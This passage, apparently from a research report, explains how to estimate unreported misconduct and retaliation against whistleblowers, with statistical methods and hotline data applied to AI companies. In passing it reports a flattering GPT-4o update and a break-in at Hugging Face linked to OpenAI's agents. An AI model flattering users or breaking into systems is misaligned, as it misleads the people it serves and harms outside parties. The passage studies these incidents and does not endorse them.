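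In the latest survey by the New Zealand Ombudsman, the public sector watchdog, 24% of people said they had witnessed serious wrongdoing at work. Of those, 37% had made a protected disclosure, down from half in 2025. Some of the other 63% may still have raised the problem. A protected disclosure is a report that meets certain legal conditions, and a worker who mentioned the problem to a manager might not think of it as one.

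Whether employees report misconduct also depends on who is involved. ECI found that employees reported 66% of misconduct by a single person but 57% of company-wide misconduct. Brown and his colleagues likewise found that people were less likely to report wrongdoing that involved several people or someone senior. If this carries over to AI companies, a tester who catches one colleague skipping an evaluation is more likely to report it than one who realises that the whole launch team has agreed to skip it, which is usually more dangerous.

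Differences between employers were large. In some Australian agencies, fewer than 10% of staff who saw serious wrongdoing did nothing, while in at least one agency in each jurisdiction more than half did nothing. The share of whistleblowers who said that managers had treated them badly ranged from nearly zero to 46%. Some of that range may be due to chance, because the survey found only about 920 public interest whistleblowers, or roughly eight per agency. Even if every agency had the same 18% rate of bad treatment by managers, one with eight whistleblowers would have a one in five chance of having no cases. The researchers may have compared only the larger agencies, which would reduce this problem. Either way, a national average is a poor guide to any one employer.

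### Later and larger surveys

Brown also led a successor project, *Whistling While They Work 2*. It covered public bodies, private companies and non-profits in Australia and New Zealand, according to Victoria University of Wellington (2018), one of the universities involved. Its report *Clean as a whistle* (2019) describes it as the first large-scale project on how both business and government manage whistleblowing. According to a newsletter article from IBAC, the anti-corruption commission of the state of Victoria, the project drew on the experience of 17,778 people in 46 organisations. Managers or colleagues treated the whistleblower badly in 41% of cases, and some kind of negative repercussion followed in 81%.

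In the United States, researchers have surveyed workforces since at least the early 1980s. *When do people whistle-blow?* (Fradera, 2012) reports that Miceli and colleagues collected 3,288 questionnaires from military and civilian staff at one military base, asking whether they had perceived wrongdoing and whom, if anyone, they had told. Near's conclusion from such surveys matches the Australian data. She told Management Issues that most whistleblowers report internally first and that 80% of them stop there, contrary to the stereotype that they start with the media.

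Repeating a survey can also reveal a trend, which a count of news stories can't do reliably. In *Blowing the Whistle* (2011), the U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board, which protects federal employees against unfair treatment, compared its 2010 survey of federal staff with a similar one from 1992. A smaller share of employees perceived wrongdoing in 2010 than in 1992.

Retaliation rates varied most widely in ECI's survey of American workers. At companies with the most effective ethics programmes, 4% of people who reported misconduct said they suffered retaliation, compared with 53% at companies without effective programmes. Good programmes probably reduce retaliation, but these figures may exaggerate the effect. If the survey relied on employees to judge both the programme and their own treatment, someone whose manager had punished them for reporting would be unlikely to call the programme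 effective.

### Why the retaliation rates differ

| Source | People in the sample | What counts as retaliation | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rothschild and Miethe's research, as told to Joshi | Mainly callers to a support service | Firing, or forced resignation or retirement | 69% (internal reports), about 84% (external) |
| Martin | People who wrote to him for advice | Reprisals of any kind | At least 90% |
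| Vandekerckhove and Phillips | Callers to an advice line | Any reprisal after the first attempt | 35% to 97% |
| Brown | Current public officials | Bad treatment by managers or colleagues | 22% |
| Successor project, as reported by IBAC | Staff of 46 public and private organisations | Bad treatment by managers or colleagues | 41% |
| Successor project, as reported by IBAC | The same | Any negative repercussion | 81% |
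| ECI | American workers | Retaliation, as the worker saw it | 4% to 53%, depending on the ethics programme |

Of the famous whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied, 57% to 67% suffered retaliation, a rate between those for people who sought help and for the officials in Brown's survey. The table shows that part of the difference comes from how retaliation is defined rather than from selection. Counting every negative repercussion raises the successor project's rate from 41% to 81% in the same sample.

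The definition also affects how much selection it would take to produce Martin's 90%. If 22% of all whistleblowers suffer reprisals, those who suffered them would have to be about 32 times as likely to write to Martin as those who didn't. That could be true, since someone whose report went well has almost no reason to ask a stranger for advice. If the true rate is 41%, the factor is 13. But if Martin's correspondents mean any negative repercussion, and the true rate is 81%, the factor is only about two. People who ask for help might therefore not be very unusual in having suffered mild reprisals.

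Dismissal is different, because Rothschild and Miethe's rate can't hold for whistleblowers in general. In Brown's survey, about 120 of every 1,000 officials still in their jobs had blown the whistle in the previous two years. If agencies had pushed out 69% of all whistleblowers, those 120 would be the 31% who kept their jobs, and another 267 would have lost theirs. Brown's national estimate of 197,000 public interest whistleblowers would then imply that Australian governments had forced out around 440,000 public servants in two years for speaking up, too many to go unnoticed. Private American employers can dismiss people far more easily, so their rate could well be higher, but selection must explain most of the difference.

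Brown's project included a more direct test, in which researchers also gave a longer questionnaire to 138 whistleblowers who volunteered at 15 of the agencies. Of the volunteers, 70% had kept their report inside the agency throughout, compared with 90% of the whistleblowers in the main survey. The share who went outside was therefore three times as high among the volunteers, although the country, sector and research team were the same. The volunteers had reported a few years earlier, which gave some of them more time to take the matter further, but the people most willing to answer a long questionnaire probably also had the most eventful cases.

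The difference between 22% in Brown's first project and 41% in the second is harder to explain. According to IBAC's article, mistreatment in the public sector appears to have changed little over the decade, so government managers probably didn't cause the increase by behaving worse. Private employers may treat whistleblowers worse, but the gap would have to be large. If half of the whistleblowers in the second project worked for public bodies and 22% of them were mistreated, the rate for the rest would have to be 60%. It seems more likely that the two projects asked somewhat different questions or counted different people as whistleblowers, so anyone quoting either figure should say which project it came from.

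Severity also matters, and correcting for it can make the outlook worse for an individual. Brown and his colleagues found that mistreatment was more common when the wrongdoing was serious, when the wrongdoer was senior to the whistleblower, and when the matter went outside the agency. *What Happens After Whistleblowing?* (Edirisinghe, Vleugels and colleagues, 2025), a review of 34 studies, likewise reports that serious wrongdoing went with more extensive retaliation. People with such cases are probably over-represented among those who ask for help. The 22% averages over many smaller matters, so it offers little reassurance to an AI researcher who believes that executives are hiding a dangerous result. That researcher's risk could be closer to what Martin's correspondents describe.

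Some of the remaining difference is in how severe the retaliation was. In one study that Miceli co-wrote, retaliation included a poor performance appraisal (15%) and closer scrutiny by management (14%), according to its publisher, INFORMS. Rothschild and Miethe counted lost jobs. A bad appraisal can damage a career, but grouping it with job loss makes the rates look more comparable than they are.

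### What workforce surveys miss

Brown's main survey included only current public employees, so it missed anyone who had left the public service because of what happened to them. This is a serious gap in a study of retaliation, because the people treated worst are the most likely to leave. Brown writes that even on an "excessively pessimistic" view of what happened to former staff, the share of whistleblowers who suffered mistreatment would be unlikely to exceed 30%. For the share to rise from 22% to 30%, about one whistleblower in ten would have to have left, all of them after mistreatment.

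That is a reasonable allowance for a civil service, where people tend to stay, but it might be too small for an industry where people often change jobs. If 30% of whistleblowers had left a company after being mistreated, and a survey found that 22% of those who stayed had been mistreated, the true rate would be 45%. A survey of an AI company would need to include former employees, some of whom may have signed agreements that make them reluctant to answer.

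People who stay but don't return the questionnaire can shift the result in either direction. Those with a grievance may be eager to describe it, or they may be too wary or too tired of the subject to respond. If mistreated whistleblowers were half as likely to respond as the others, a measured mistreatment rate of 22% would correspond to a true rate of 36%. If they were twice as likely to respond, the true rate would be 12%. Sending out more questionnaires wouldn't narrow this range. Employers also have to agree to take part, and those with the most to hide have good reason to refuse.

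Surveys usually measure what employees believe. An official who says they saw wrongdoing may have misunderstood a legitimate decision, and one who blames a poor appraisal on a report may have deserved it. Retaliation can also go unnoticed by its target, as when a manager quietly leaves someone off a promotion list. Edirisinghe and colleagues found that 31 of the 34 studies they reviewed took only the whistleblower's perspective. Most of the research also collected data at a single point in time, so it could easily miss later retaliation. Because 26 of the studies had American participants, the findings may not apply to countries with different laws and workplace cultures.

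People may also exaggerate how often they speak up. Fischer and Gollwitzer (2023), in *Whistleblowing Paradigms*, compared ways of studying whistleblowing. More than 60% of people said they would report wrongdoing when asked about an imaginary situation, but fewer than 40% reported it in laboratory experiments and games played for money. In one such experiment, a researcher asked students to recommend a study to fellow students as "exciting" although it had supposedly caused panic and hallucinations, and counted how many complained to an ethics committee through a box on the wall.

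The artificial setting may explain part of that difference, since a student has less at stake in a one-hour experiment than an employee has at work. But the difference is still a good reason not to rely on surveys that ask AI staff whether they *would* report a danger. Fischer and Gollwitzer consider questions about past behaviour more reliable, because an employee who never reported anything would have to lie to claim otherwise. They still rate such surveys as only moderately resistant to the wish to look good. If some of Brown's respondents claimed reports they hadn't made, silence is more common than the survey suggests.

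Fear of being identified probably biases the figures in the same direction. An employee too frightened to use an anonymous hotline may not trust an anonymous questionnaire either, especially if the employer sent it. Researchers can collect the answers themselves and publish results only for large groups, which protects people in a government department with thousands of staff but is much harder to do at an AI company whose safety team has three members. A questionnaire that asked for job title and department would identify each of them, so their safest answer would be that they had seen nothing wrong.

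## Estimating the cases nobody sees

A survey needs employees who will answer and, usually, an employer who lets researchers in. When either is missing, researchers can sometimes estimate the number of hidden cases from the known ones. Economists have used one such method for accounting fraud and another for tax evasion, which people also have good reasons to hide. Two simpler methods need only arithmetic. All four methods depend on assumptions about missing information, some much safer than others.

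### What came out after Arthur Andersen fell

Until 2001 Arthur Andersen audited about a fifth of America's large public companies. Then an accounting scandal at one of its clients, the energy company Enron, destroyed both firms. Andersen's other clients had to hire new auditors, who had strong reasons to check the old books. Journalists and short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) also looked for similar fraud at these companies. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) compares these former Andersen clients, which were under unusually heavy scrutiny, with companies under closer to ordinary scrutiny.

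The study covered 353 former Andersen clients and 2,404 other companies, all with assets above $750 million. It counted misconduct that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. This misconduct began before anyone expected the scandal, so the extra scrutiny could expose it but could not have deterred it.

One of their measures was restatements, in which a company corrects its published accounts for something worse than a clerical error. Their results imply that about 14% of the former Andersen clients had to restate, against 5% of the others. Suppose that both groups had misreported equally often, and that heavy scrutiny exposed everything. Then about 14% of the companies in each group had something to find, and ordinary scrutiny found roughly a third of it. In general:

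share of fraud normally caught = rate exposed at other companies / rate exposed at former Andersen clients

Dyck and colleagues estimate this share at 33%, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%. The figure combines restatements with frauds that auditors uncovered, the two kinds that new auditors were best placed to find. The estimate was 47% using securities lawsuits alone and 52% using SEC enforcement actions. They divide the known rate of securities fraud by 33% to estimate that 10% of large public companies commit it in an average year (7% to 14%). This is alleged fraud, because the companies settled before any verdict.

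If Andersen's clients were already more dishonest than other companies, the method exaggerates how much fraud is hidden. For example, if they committed fraud one and a half times as often, ordinary scrutiny would be catching half of all fraud rather than a third. Dyck and colleagues tested for this with eight measures covering 1998 to 2000, and Andersen's clients did not look significantly worse on any of them. They also repeated the comparison for 2004 to 2006, when suspicion of Andersen's former clients should have faded, and found no significant difference.

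The other assumption is almost certainly false, since even suspicious auditors miss some fraud. The Enron scandal probably also made people look harder at companies that had never used Andersen. Both problems inflate the estimated share of fraud that is ordinarily caught, so Dyck and colleagues treat their estimate as an upper limit.

Some of the results depend on very few cases. Auditors uncovered only 21 of the frauds, and the published rates imply that seven of those were at former Andersen clients. When Dyck and colleagues left out communication and transport companies, the estimate from auditor-detected frauds rose from 29% to 59%, apparently because this excluded four of the seven. The estimate from the 168 restatements stayed between 31% and 37% whichever industry they left out.

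### Inspectors who miss different amounts

Scrutiny also varies in ordinary times because some inspectors are better than others. The economist Jonathan Feinstein used this variation in a method called detection-controlled estimation. It fits two equations together, one for how likely a violation is and one for how likely an inspector is to find a violation that exists. If an inspection finds nothing, there may have been no violation or the inspector may have missed one, and the model allows for both.

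Suppose two inspectors visit similar plants, and the first finds violations at 40% of them while the second finds them at 20%. The second inspector must be catching about half as much as the first. The true share of plants with violations is harder to establish. It is 40% if the first inspector catches everything, but 80% if the first inspector catches only half.

*The Safety Regulation of U.S. Nuclear Power Plants* (Feinstein, 1989) applied the method to more than 1,000 inspections by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. It ranked plants by their tendency to break the rules, compared inspectors' detection rates, and studied whether undetected violations were related to abnormal events at the plants. *An Econometric Analysis of Income Tax Evasion and Its Detection* (Feinstein, 1991) applied it to American tax audits and estimated that examiners found about 50 cents of every dollar evaded.

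The tax authority had reached almost the same total by a different method. It had given some returns to a second set of examiners with extra records, and used what they found to scale up the results of its ordinary audits. For 1987 it estimated $84.9 billion of evasion, and Feinstein estimated $83.7 billion. Both totals include the same figure of about $18 billion, because Feinstein re-estimated only evasion by individuals who had filed a return. The two estimates are still close without it.

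Feinstein warns that the estimate of the absolute level of evasion is the weakest part of the method. The same amount of detected evasion could result from widespread evasion that examiners mostly miss or from limited evasion that they mostly catch, and in one version of the model the data cannot distinguish the two. His estimates in effect use the best examiners in the data as a benchmark, and the share of evasion those examiners caught ranged from about 75% to over 90% depending on the model. Comparisons between examiners are more reliable.

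The same ambiguity affects simpler statistics. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Nation’s Nuclear Power Plants Average a Fine a Week in Safety Penalties* (1991), officials said conditions at nuclear plants had improved over the previous decade, yet the number of violations that led to fines had stayed fairly constant. Both could be true if inspectors had become better at finding violations, or if employees had reported more of them.

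Bizet, Bonev and Lévêque (2017), in *Evaluating the effect of local monitoring on nuclear safety*, object that Feinstein's nuclear results rely on strong assumptions about the statistical distribution of unobserved factors. They call these assumptions "rather arbitrary" because no economic theory supports them. Their own study of French nuclear plants used automatic reactor shutdowns, which managers can't hide because electricity output drops. Managers have more discretion over reporting other incidents, so comparing the two kinds helps to separate changes in safety from changes in honesty. They found that giving a local monitoring commission another €2,000 a year raised managers' compliance with the reporting rules by about 1%, with no significant effect on safety. More reported incidents where a commission's funding had risen would therefore be a sign of better reporting.

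### Two incomplete lists

Suppose a company's register holds 40 concerns from the past year. A confidential staff survey finds 30, and 12 of those are also in the register. The register therefore caught 12 of the survey's 30 concerns, or 40%. If it caught the same share of all concerns, its 40 entries are 40% of the total:

40 × 30 / 12 = 100

The two lists together contain 58 different concerns, which leaves an estimated 42 on neither. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They mark the fish in one catch, put them back, and count how many marked fish are in the next catch.

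The calculation assumes that being on one list doesn't affect a concern's chance of being on the other. This may be nearly true when the method is used to count fish, but it isn't when employees are afraid to report concerns. Suppose another 50 concerns are held by people who would never use the register or answer a survey. Neither list would change, so the estimate would still be 100 when the true total was 150.

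The estimate can also be too high, because people who have already filed a report may not bother to describe it again in the survey. If six of the 12 people on both lists had skipped the survey, it would have found 24 concerns, six of them in the register, and the estimate would have risen to 160. Chance also matters when there are so few matches. Nine matches instead of 12 would give an estimate of 133, and 15 would give 80.

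Matching the lists is also hard. An anonymous survey can't include names, so researchers would have to ask employees whether they reported the concern through a channel that keeps records, and someone who told a manager may not know whether the manager recorded it. Researchers would also need to decide whether two engineers worried about the same skipped test count as one concern or two.

According to the Los Angeles Times article *Study Faults NRC on Problems at Nuclear Plants*, a watchdog group compared an industry body's secret inspection reports on American nuclear plants with the regulator's public ones. It found a range of safety problems that the regulator had apparently neither investigated nor made public. This is good evidence that the public reports were incomplete. Estimating how many problems both sets of inspectors had missed would also have required a count of the problems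 they had both found.

The same method would not work with two collections of public AI cases, such as AIWI's and another compiled from the news. Both would depend on what journalists had published, so they would overlap heavily and the estimate would be close to the number of cases already known. It would leave out concerns that never reached a journalist.

### Bounds

Suppose 100 people at a company raised concerns last year, and a researcher asks all of them what happened. Sixty answer, and 45 of those say the company resolved their concern. The company might announce a resolution rate of 75%, but that assumes it resolved the same share of the other 40 people's concerns. If it resolved none of them, the true rate is 45%. If it resolved all of them, the rate is 85%. The true rate must fall between these bounds, whatever people's reasons for not answering.

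The gap between the bounds equals the share of people who didn't answer. If 90 of the 100 people had answered and 68 had said that the company resolved their concern, the bounds would be 68% and 78%. A researcher can also narrow the bounds with an assumption. If people who didn't answer fared no better than those who did, the rate in the first example can't exceed 75%. This assumption is reasonable if employees with bad experiences are afraid to answer, but wrong if satisfied employees don't bother to answer.

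Bounds are reliable only if the counts behind them are accurate. Some people may say the company resolved their concern because a manager told them so, when nothing had changed. The researcher also needs to know about everyone who raised a concern. If another 50 people had spoken to managers who wrote nothing down, the company would have resolved between 45 and 135 of 150 concerns, and the bounds would widen to 30% and 90%.

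Public cases can also help put limits on the share of concerns a company resolves, once the company says how many it received. If employees raised 200 concerns and outsiders can document six that the company failed to resolve, its resolution rate is at most 97%. If the company can document 80 that it resolved, the rate is at least 40%. That range is wide, but without the total, outsiders couldn't put any useful limits on the rate.

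### What could work at AI companies

Bounds suit AI companies best because they don't require many companies or a large workforce. If only 20 people at a company raised concerns and 16 of them describe what happened, the bounds are as valid as they would be with 2,000 people. The two-list method could also work inside a large company that kept a register and let outsiders run the survey. The most frightened employees would probably avoid both lists, so the result would be more useful as a rough minimum than as an estimate of the total.

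The economists' methods need much more data than AI companies can provide. Dyck and colleagues had 2,757 companies, while METR counted twelve AI companies with a published safety framework in 2025. If a fifth of those twelve suddenly came under heavy scrutiny, only two or three companies could be compared with the rest, and any difference could easily be due to their particular managers. Counting employees instead of companies gives a larger sample, but colleagues share the same bosses and the same hotline, so a thousand colleagues provide much less information than a thousand companies.

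Any estimate also depends on what counts as a valid concern. Even in accounting, which has detailed rules, Dyck and colleagues estimate that 10% of large companies commit securities fraud in an average year but 41% misreport their accounts. AI companies have no agreed standard for when a concern is valid, so two careful researchers' estimates could differ by even more. Researchers could count only noncompliance reports that records can confirm, such as a claim that a team skipped a required test. This would make the estimate more reliable but leave out many of the most serious disputes, such as whether a model is too dangerous to release.

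Detection-controlled estimation would need many inspections by different people, and AI companies have no inspections comparable to the nuclear regulator's. The three researchers OpenAI fired in October 2026 urged the company to keep its promise to allow third-party safety monitors inside, according to ABC News. If several companies let in a rotating group of monitors for years, researchers could compare what different monitors found. One monitor at one company would not be enough, because a clean report could mean that the company was careful or that the monitor missed problems.

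Researchers could more easily borrow the idea of studying events that nobody can hide. ChatGPT's users saw the flattering GPT-4o update, and the break-in at Hugging Face had a victim outside OpenAI. Researchers could collect incidents like these and check whether an employee had warned of the problem and what managers did about it. In both cases, somebody reportedly had doubts beforehand and the company went ahead. Two incidents are far too few to estimate a rate, and even a hundred would leave out every warning that prevented an incident. But a larger collection would show how often employees foresaw the problem, and a case's inclusion would not depend on someone resigning or talking to a reporter.

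Even with an accurate estimate of how often failures become public, we couldn't calculate the share of concerns that were resolved without knowing the total number raised. Dyck and colleagues' figure of one third is based on corporate fraud, and there is no good reason to expect it to hold for safety concerns at AI companies.

### Looking for a shock

For now, AI labs largely decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. Nolan's article on the OpenAI firings says they alone decide, which is slightly too strong because leaks and outside researchers have exposed some incidents. To help estimate the unseen cases, a shock like Andersen's collapse would have to take away much of the labs' control over whether the public learns of concerns that had already arisen.

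OpenAI's release of former employees from their non-disparagement terms in May 2024 comes fairly close to a natural experiment. The employees hadn't expected the release, so it could not have influenced the concerns they raised before it. Researchers could count how many of those concerns later became public and compare them with concerns from former employees of a company whose terms hadn't changed. However, the release let people criticise OpenAI but not reveal confidential information, so many may have stayed quiet anyway. It also came amid resignations and intense press coverage, which could have brought out the same stories.

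The numbers would probably be too small as well. Suppose that ten of 500 former OpenAI employees described an old concern after the release, compared with four of 500 elsewhere. By the logic of the Andersen study, at most 40% of such concerns normally become public. But the 95% confidence interval would run from about 13% to more than 100%, so the release might have made no difference.

METR and Redwood Research's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in is less suitable. It examined the behaviour of OpenAI's agents rather than the company's handling of employees' concerns, and it covered one incident at one company. The disputed firing of Korbak, OpenAI's contact for the investigation, may also have made later concerns harder to see by making colleagues more careful about what they tell outsiders. A comparison of the number of concerns before and after the investigation would reflect the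 effects of both the scrutiny and the firings.

The inquiries into OpenAI by California's attorney general and the Federal Trade Commission could reveal the most if the records they collect become public, since those might include concerns that the company resolved. But OpenAI came under suspicion partly because of its own incidents, whereas Andersen's clients came under suspicion because of their auditor's work for another company. A search of OpenAI's files might therefore find more unresolved concerns than a search of another company's, even if both companies normally hid the same share.

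A better shock would expose internal reports at several AI companies for a reason unrelated to their own conduct, such as a data breach at a firm that ran hotlines for all of them.

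## What internal report statistics reveal in other fields

A company that runs reporting hotlines for thousands of employers has let researchers study its records, and a few public bodies publish their own counts of internal reports. These statistics include many concerns that ended without publicity, which news coverage nearly always misses. But they are easy to misread, because the same number can be a good sign at one organisation and a bad sign at another.

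### More reports, fewer lawsuits

NAVEX, an American company, sells whistleblower hotlines and case-management software to employers. *Whistleblowers Are a Sign of Healthy Companies* (Stubben and Welch, 2018) analyses more than 1.2 million NAVEX records of internal reports by employees of public American companies. NAVEX withheld names and the text of the reports, so Stubben and Welch studied how heavily each company used its reporting system.

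They measured use in three ways: how many reports employees filed, how much information each report contained, and how often managers opened and reviewed the reports. A one-standard-deviation increase in use (roughly the gap between an average company and one in the top sixth) was associated with 3.9% fewer pending lawsuits the next year and 8.9% less money paid in settlements. Over three years, the differences were 6.9% and 20.4%. Audit Analytics' *Considering Internal Whistleblower Systems When Evaluating External Risk* describes a larger version of the study, with nearly two million reports. In that version, companies with more reports also paid fewer government fines.

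Companies whose hotlines received more reports faced fewer lawsuits, although many executives would have expected more. If a high number of reports mainly reflected a lot of wrongdoing, these companies should have been sued more often, so the number probably also reflects other things, such as employees' willingness to report and managers' willingness to respond.

This doesn't prove that a busier hotline prevents lawsuits. Companies that used their hotlines heavily also tended to be older and more profitable, with shareholders who had more power over management, and such companies may face fewer lawsuits for other reasons. Researchers can adjust for age and profits, but adjusting for how careful a company's managers are is much harder. The measure of hotline use adds to this problem because it partly counts how often managers read the reports. Attentive managers would raise a company's score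 and would probably also settle disputes early, even if the hotline contributed nothing.

Timing could also make hotlines look more effective than they are. A company may promote its hotline after losing an expensive lawsuit, and its lawsuits may then return to their usual level whether or not the hotline helped. Researchers could get more convincing evidence by picking companies at random to promote their hotlines and comparing them with the rest.

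Stubben and Welch also found no link between internal reports and reports to regulators. They take this as a sign that companies with many internal reports don't have more or worse problems. That doesn't quite follow, because a company could have twice as many problems as another but handle them well enough to halve the share that employees take to regulators. It would then have twice as many internal reports and the same number of external ones.

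Lawsuits are also a poor measure of the risks that worry AI safety staff, because a model with weak safeguards may harm nobody for years.

### When nobody reports anything

The number of reports a company receives is the number of problems its employees notice multiplied by the share they report. A company would receive eight reports if its employees noticed 40 problems and reported 20% of them, or if they noticed ten and reported 80%.

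Compliance officers told Stubben and Welch that many executive teams had a "goal" of zero reports. A company can easily reach that goal by not telling employees that the hotline exists or by making them uncomfortable using it.

Australia's corporate regulator, ASIC (2025), asked 134 companies about the year to June 2025, and 30 said they had received no whistleblower reports. Six of the 30 had more than 2,500 employees. The median company received 0.22 reports per 100 employees. At that rate, a company with 2,500 employees would expect five or six reports a year, and if reports arrived independently, it would have about a 0.4% chance of receiving none. The six companies were therefore unusual in some way. Their managers may have settled problems before anyone needed a formal channel, a possibility ASIC acknowledges, or their staff may not have known about the channel or trusted it.

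A year with no reports means much less at a small company. At the same reporting rate, a company with 300 employees would receive no reports in about half of all years. Several AI developers are small enough for this to matter.

ASIC also found that companies that promote their reporting channels receive more reports. Among companies with at least 5,000 employees, the median was 0.45 reports per 100 employees at those that regularly trained staff on whistleblowing, 0.19 at those that trained them only when they joined, and 0.05 at those that didn't train them. Companies of all sizes received more reports if they had a dedicated web page for them. Training employees to report fraud presumably doesn't cause fraud, so much of this difference probably comes from how often people speak up. Some of it may come from companies that introduced training because they already had serious problems.

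### Hotline benchmarks

NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026) provides the largest set of figures. It covers 2.37 million reports received in 2025 by organisations that together employ 77 million people. The table compares it with the Australian survey.

| | NAVEX, 2025 | ASIC, July 2024 to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations | 4,052, each with at least ten reports | 134, including 30 with none |
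| Reports per 100 employees | 1.65 | 0.22 |
| Anonymous reports | 55% | Over half |
| Reports the organisation upheld | 44% | 24% |
| Time to close a case | 28 days | 49 days |
| Reports alleging retaliation | 1.2% | About 3% |

NAVEX's figures are medians across organisations, except for the last row, which is a share of all reports. ASIC's figures are mostly averages, and its percentages cover only reports that qualify for legal protection, which are about 39% of the total.

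NAVEX has a commercial interest in how people read these numbers. It sells hotlines, so it benefits if companies regard a busy hotline as healthy, and it also sells customised benchmarks. It also supplied Stubben and Welch's data, so the best-known evidence for the benefits of hotlines and the main benchmark both come from its customers. That is no reason to doubt the counts, but NAVEX's interpretations, such as its description of reporting systems as "strong and widely used", call for more caution.

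The NAVEX benchmark has its own selection bias because it leaves out any organisation that received fewer than ten reports in the year. This matters most for small companies. A company with 500 employees is included only if it receives at least two reports per 100 employees, which is above the overall median. That probably helps explain why organisations with fewer than 2,500 employees have a median of 3.27, while every larger size group is below 1.4. An AI company with 500 employees and five reports might seem to have worryingly few reports compared with the benchmark, which excludes companies with that few.

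Counting methods also differ. Organisations that record only phone and web reports have a median of 1.06 reports per 100 employees, compared with 2.36 for those that also record emails, letters and conversations with managers. A company could double its count by asking managers to log what people already tell them. ASIC compared Australian companies with a NAVEX median of 2.21 for 2024, which matches NAVEX's figure for organisations that record every source. NAVEX's figure for all organisations that year was 1.57.

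Even among NAVEX's customers, the middle 80% of organisations range from 0.3 to 13.6 reports per 100 employees, so an AI company could be far from the median without being unusual.

Readers can also learn little about safety concerns from a total. Nearly half of the reports in NAVEX's data concern workplace conduct, such as harassment, rudeness and other personnel matters. Product quality and safety, probably the closest category to AI safety, accounts for 0.69%. At these rates, a company with 5,000 employees would receive about 82 reports a year but only about one on product safety every two years. AI employees may well raise safety concerns far more often than that, but a published total would not show whether they do.

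Most companies don't publish even the total number of internal reports. Welch said in Financial Advisor's *Whistleblowing Can Signal That Your Firm Is Doing Something Right* that investors typically can't see internal report data. He said it would be ideal if the public could, but he didn't know if that would ever happen.

### Speak-up guardians in the NHS

England's National Health Service has more than 1,500 Freedom to Speak Up guardians, whom workers can approach in confidence if they don't want to use other channels or have tried them without success. Guardians received 37,770 cases in the year to March 2026 (National Guardian's Office, *Freedom to Speak Up Case Data*, 2026), up from 7,087 in 2017/18. The increase probably reflects more guardians and greater awareness of them, along with any change in how often things went wrong.

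The office's tables also break the cases down by subject, the worker's profession and whether the worker was anonymous. About 17.5% of cases in 2025/26 involved patient safety or the quality of care. AI companies don't regularly publish how many concerns their staff raise or how many of those are about safety.

The tables include "perceived detriment", meaning harm that workers believe they suffered for speaking up. Guardians recorded it in 1,104 cases in 2025/26, or 2.9%. In the National Guardian's Office's *Annual Report 2025* (2025), a minister called it "particularly encouraging" that the share had stayed low and stable while cases rose.

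The figure is much lower than the 22% of whistleblowers in Brown's survey of Australian officials who said managers or colleagues had treated them badly. NHS managers may behave better, but the difference in method could also explain much of the gap. Brown's team asked every whistleblower in the sample about their treatment. A guardian learns of harm only if the worker mentions it, and a nurse who loses shifts six months after speaking up may see no point in telling the guardian. The share can also fall while the number of people harmed rises. Between 2017/18 and 2025/26, the share fell from 5.1% to 2.9%, but cases of reported harm roughly tripled, from 361 to 1,104.

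Guardians also ask workers if they would speak up again. In 2025/26, 75.9% of those who gave feedback said yes, down from 85.3% in 2019/20. The share who said no barely changed, from 2.6% to 2.8%, but the share who said they didn't know more than doubled, to 14.3%. Only 10,387 workers gave feedback, though there were 37,770 cases. If each response represents one case, the share of all workers who would speak up again could be anywhere from 21% to 93%, depending on how the others would have answered.

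High case numbers don't guarantee that staff trust the system. According to the National Guardian's Office's *Annual Report April 2025* (2026), the number of cases was almost the same as the year before, yet confidence in speaking up fell to a five-year low in the 2025 NHS Staff Survey.

The office closed at the end of June 2026. The NHS standard contract for 2026/27 still requires guardians, but NHS England, which runs the health service nationally, has taken over some of the office's work (NHS England, *The future of Freedom to Speak Up*, 2026). The Health Service Journal (2026) reported that experts warned this would have a "chilling effect" on staff. Guardians still record cases, and NHS England's *Freedom to Speak Up data collection* (2026) explains how they should do so. If cases fall in 2026/27, the cause could be fear, a change in recording or fewer problems, and the count alone won't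 show which.

### Allegations at American nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), by contrast, publishes figures on allegations that people outside the agency, including plant workers, bring to the regulator. It received between 170 and 270 a year from 2020 to 2024, according to its *Allegation Program 2024 Annual Trends Report*. The NRC's *Allegations Annual Reports* go back to 1999.

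The NRC also names the plants. Each month it updates separate lists of allegations received, allegations from on-site workers, open allegations and substantiated allegations. Another list covers allegations of discrimination, the NRC's term for retaliation against people who raise safety concerns. AI companies publish no equivalent, either individually or for the industry as a whole.

Plant-level figures can show sudden changes but not their causes. The NRC's *Reactor Allegations by CY Received* lists four allegations for the Saint Lucie plant in Florida in 2023, 21 in 2024 and three in 2025. A jump that large is very unlikely to be chance. Conditions may have got worse, many workers may have reported the same event, one person may have filed repeatedly, or staff may have lost faith in the plant's own reporting channel.

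Most plants have only a few allegations a year, so smaller changes mean little. If a plant averages three a year and nothing about it changes, it will still have no allegations in about one year out of 20 and seven or more in about one year out of 30.

The size of the workforce also affects the number of reports. At the two new reactors at Vogtle in Georgia, allegations from workers on site fell from 28 in 2022 to 5 in 2023. Construction was winding down by then, so part of the drop probably came from builders leaving.

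A high count at the NRC is also harder to see as good news than a high count on a company's hotline, because workers who trust their managers have less reason to call the regulator. To judge a plant's internal channel, it would help to also know how many concerns workers raised inside the company. A plant with 200 internal reports and three allegations to the NRC is probably in better shape than one with five internal reports and 20 allegations, but the NRC's lists include only the allegations.

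### Who decides that a report was right

The substantiation rate is the share of closed internal reports that the company's investigation upheld in whole or in part. NAVEX regards a higher rate as generally a good sign because it suggests that employees are well informed and investigations are effective. But the company is judging complaints about its own conduct, and sometimes about the executives who employ the investigators.

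A company can also raise its substantiation rate by closing its weakest investigations for "insufficient information", because NAVEX excludes those reports from the calculation. A company that receives 100 reports, upholds 22, rejects 28 and closes 50 for insufficient information has a substantiation rate of 44%. If it had rejected those 50 instead, it would have upheld the same 22 reports, but its rate would be 22%.

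Changing which reports enter the system would also change the share that are upheld. Organisations upheld 60% of reports that arrived through channels such as conversations and managers' submissions, compared with 33% of those made by phone. Some managers probably log a problem only once they know it is real.

In the Australian survey, companies upheld an average of 39% of reports where the legal team was responsible for investigating and 26% where human resources was. Companies whose average investigation took less than three weeks upheld only 15%, compared with 26% to 33% for slower ones. This could mean that quick investigations miss things, but the fast group had only four companies, and they may have received weaker reports.

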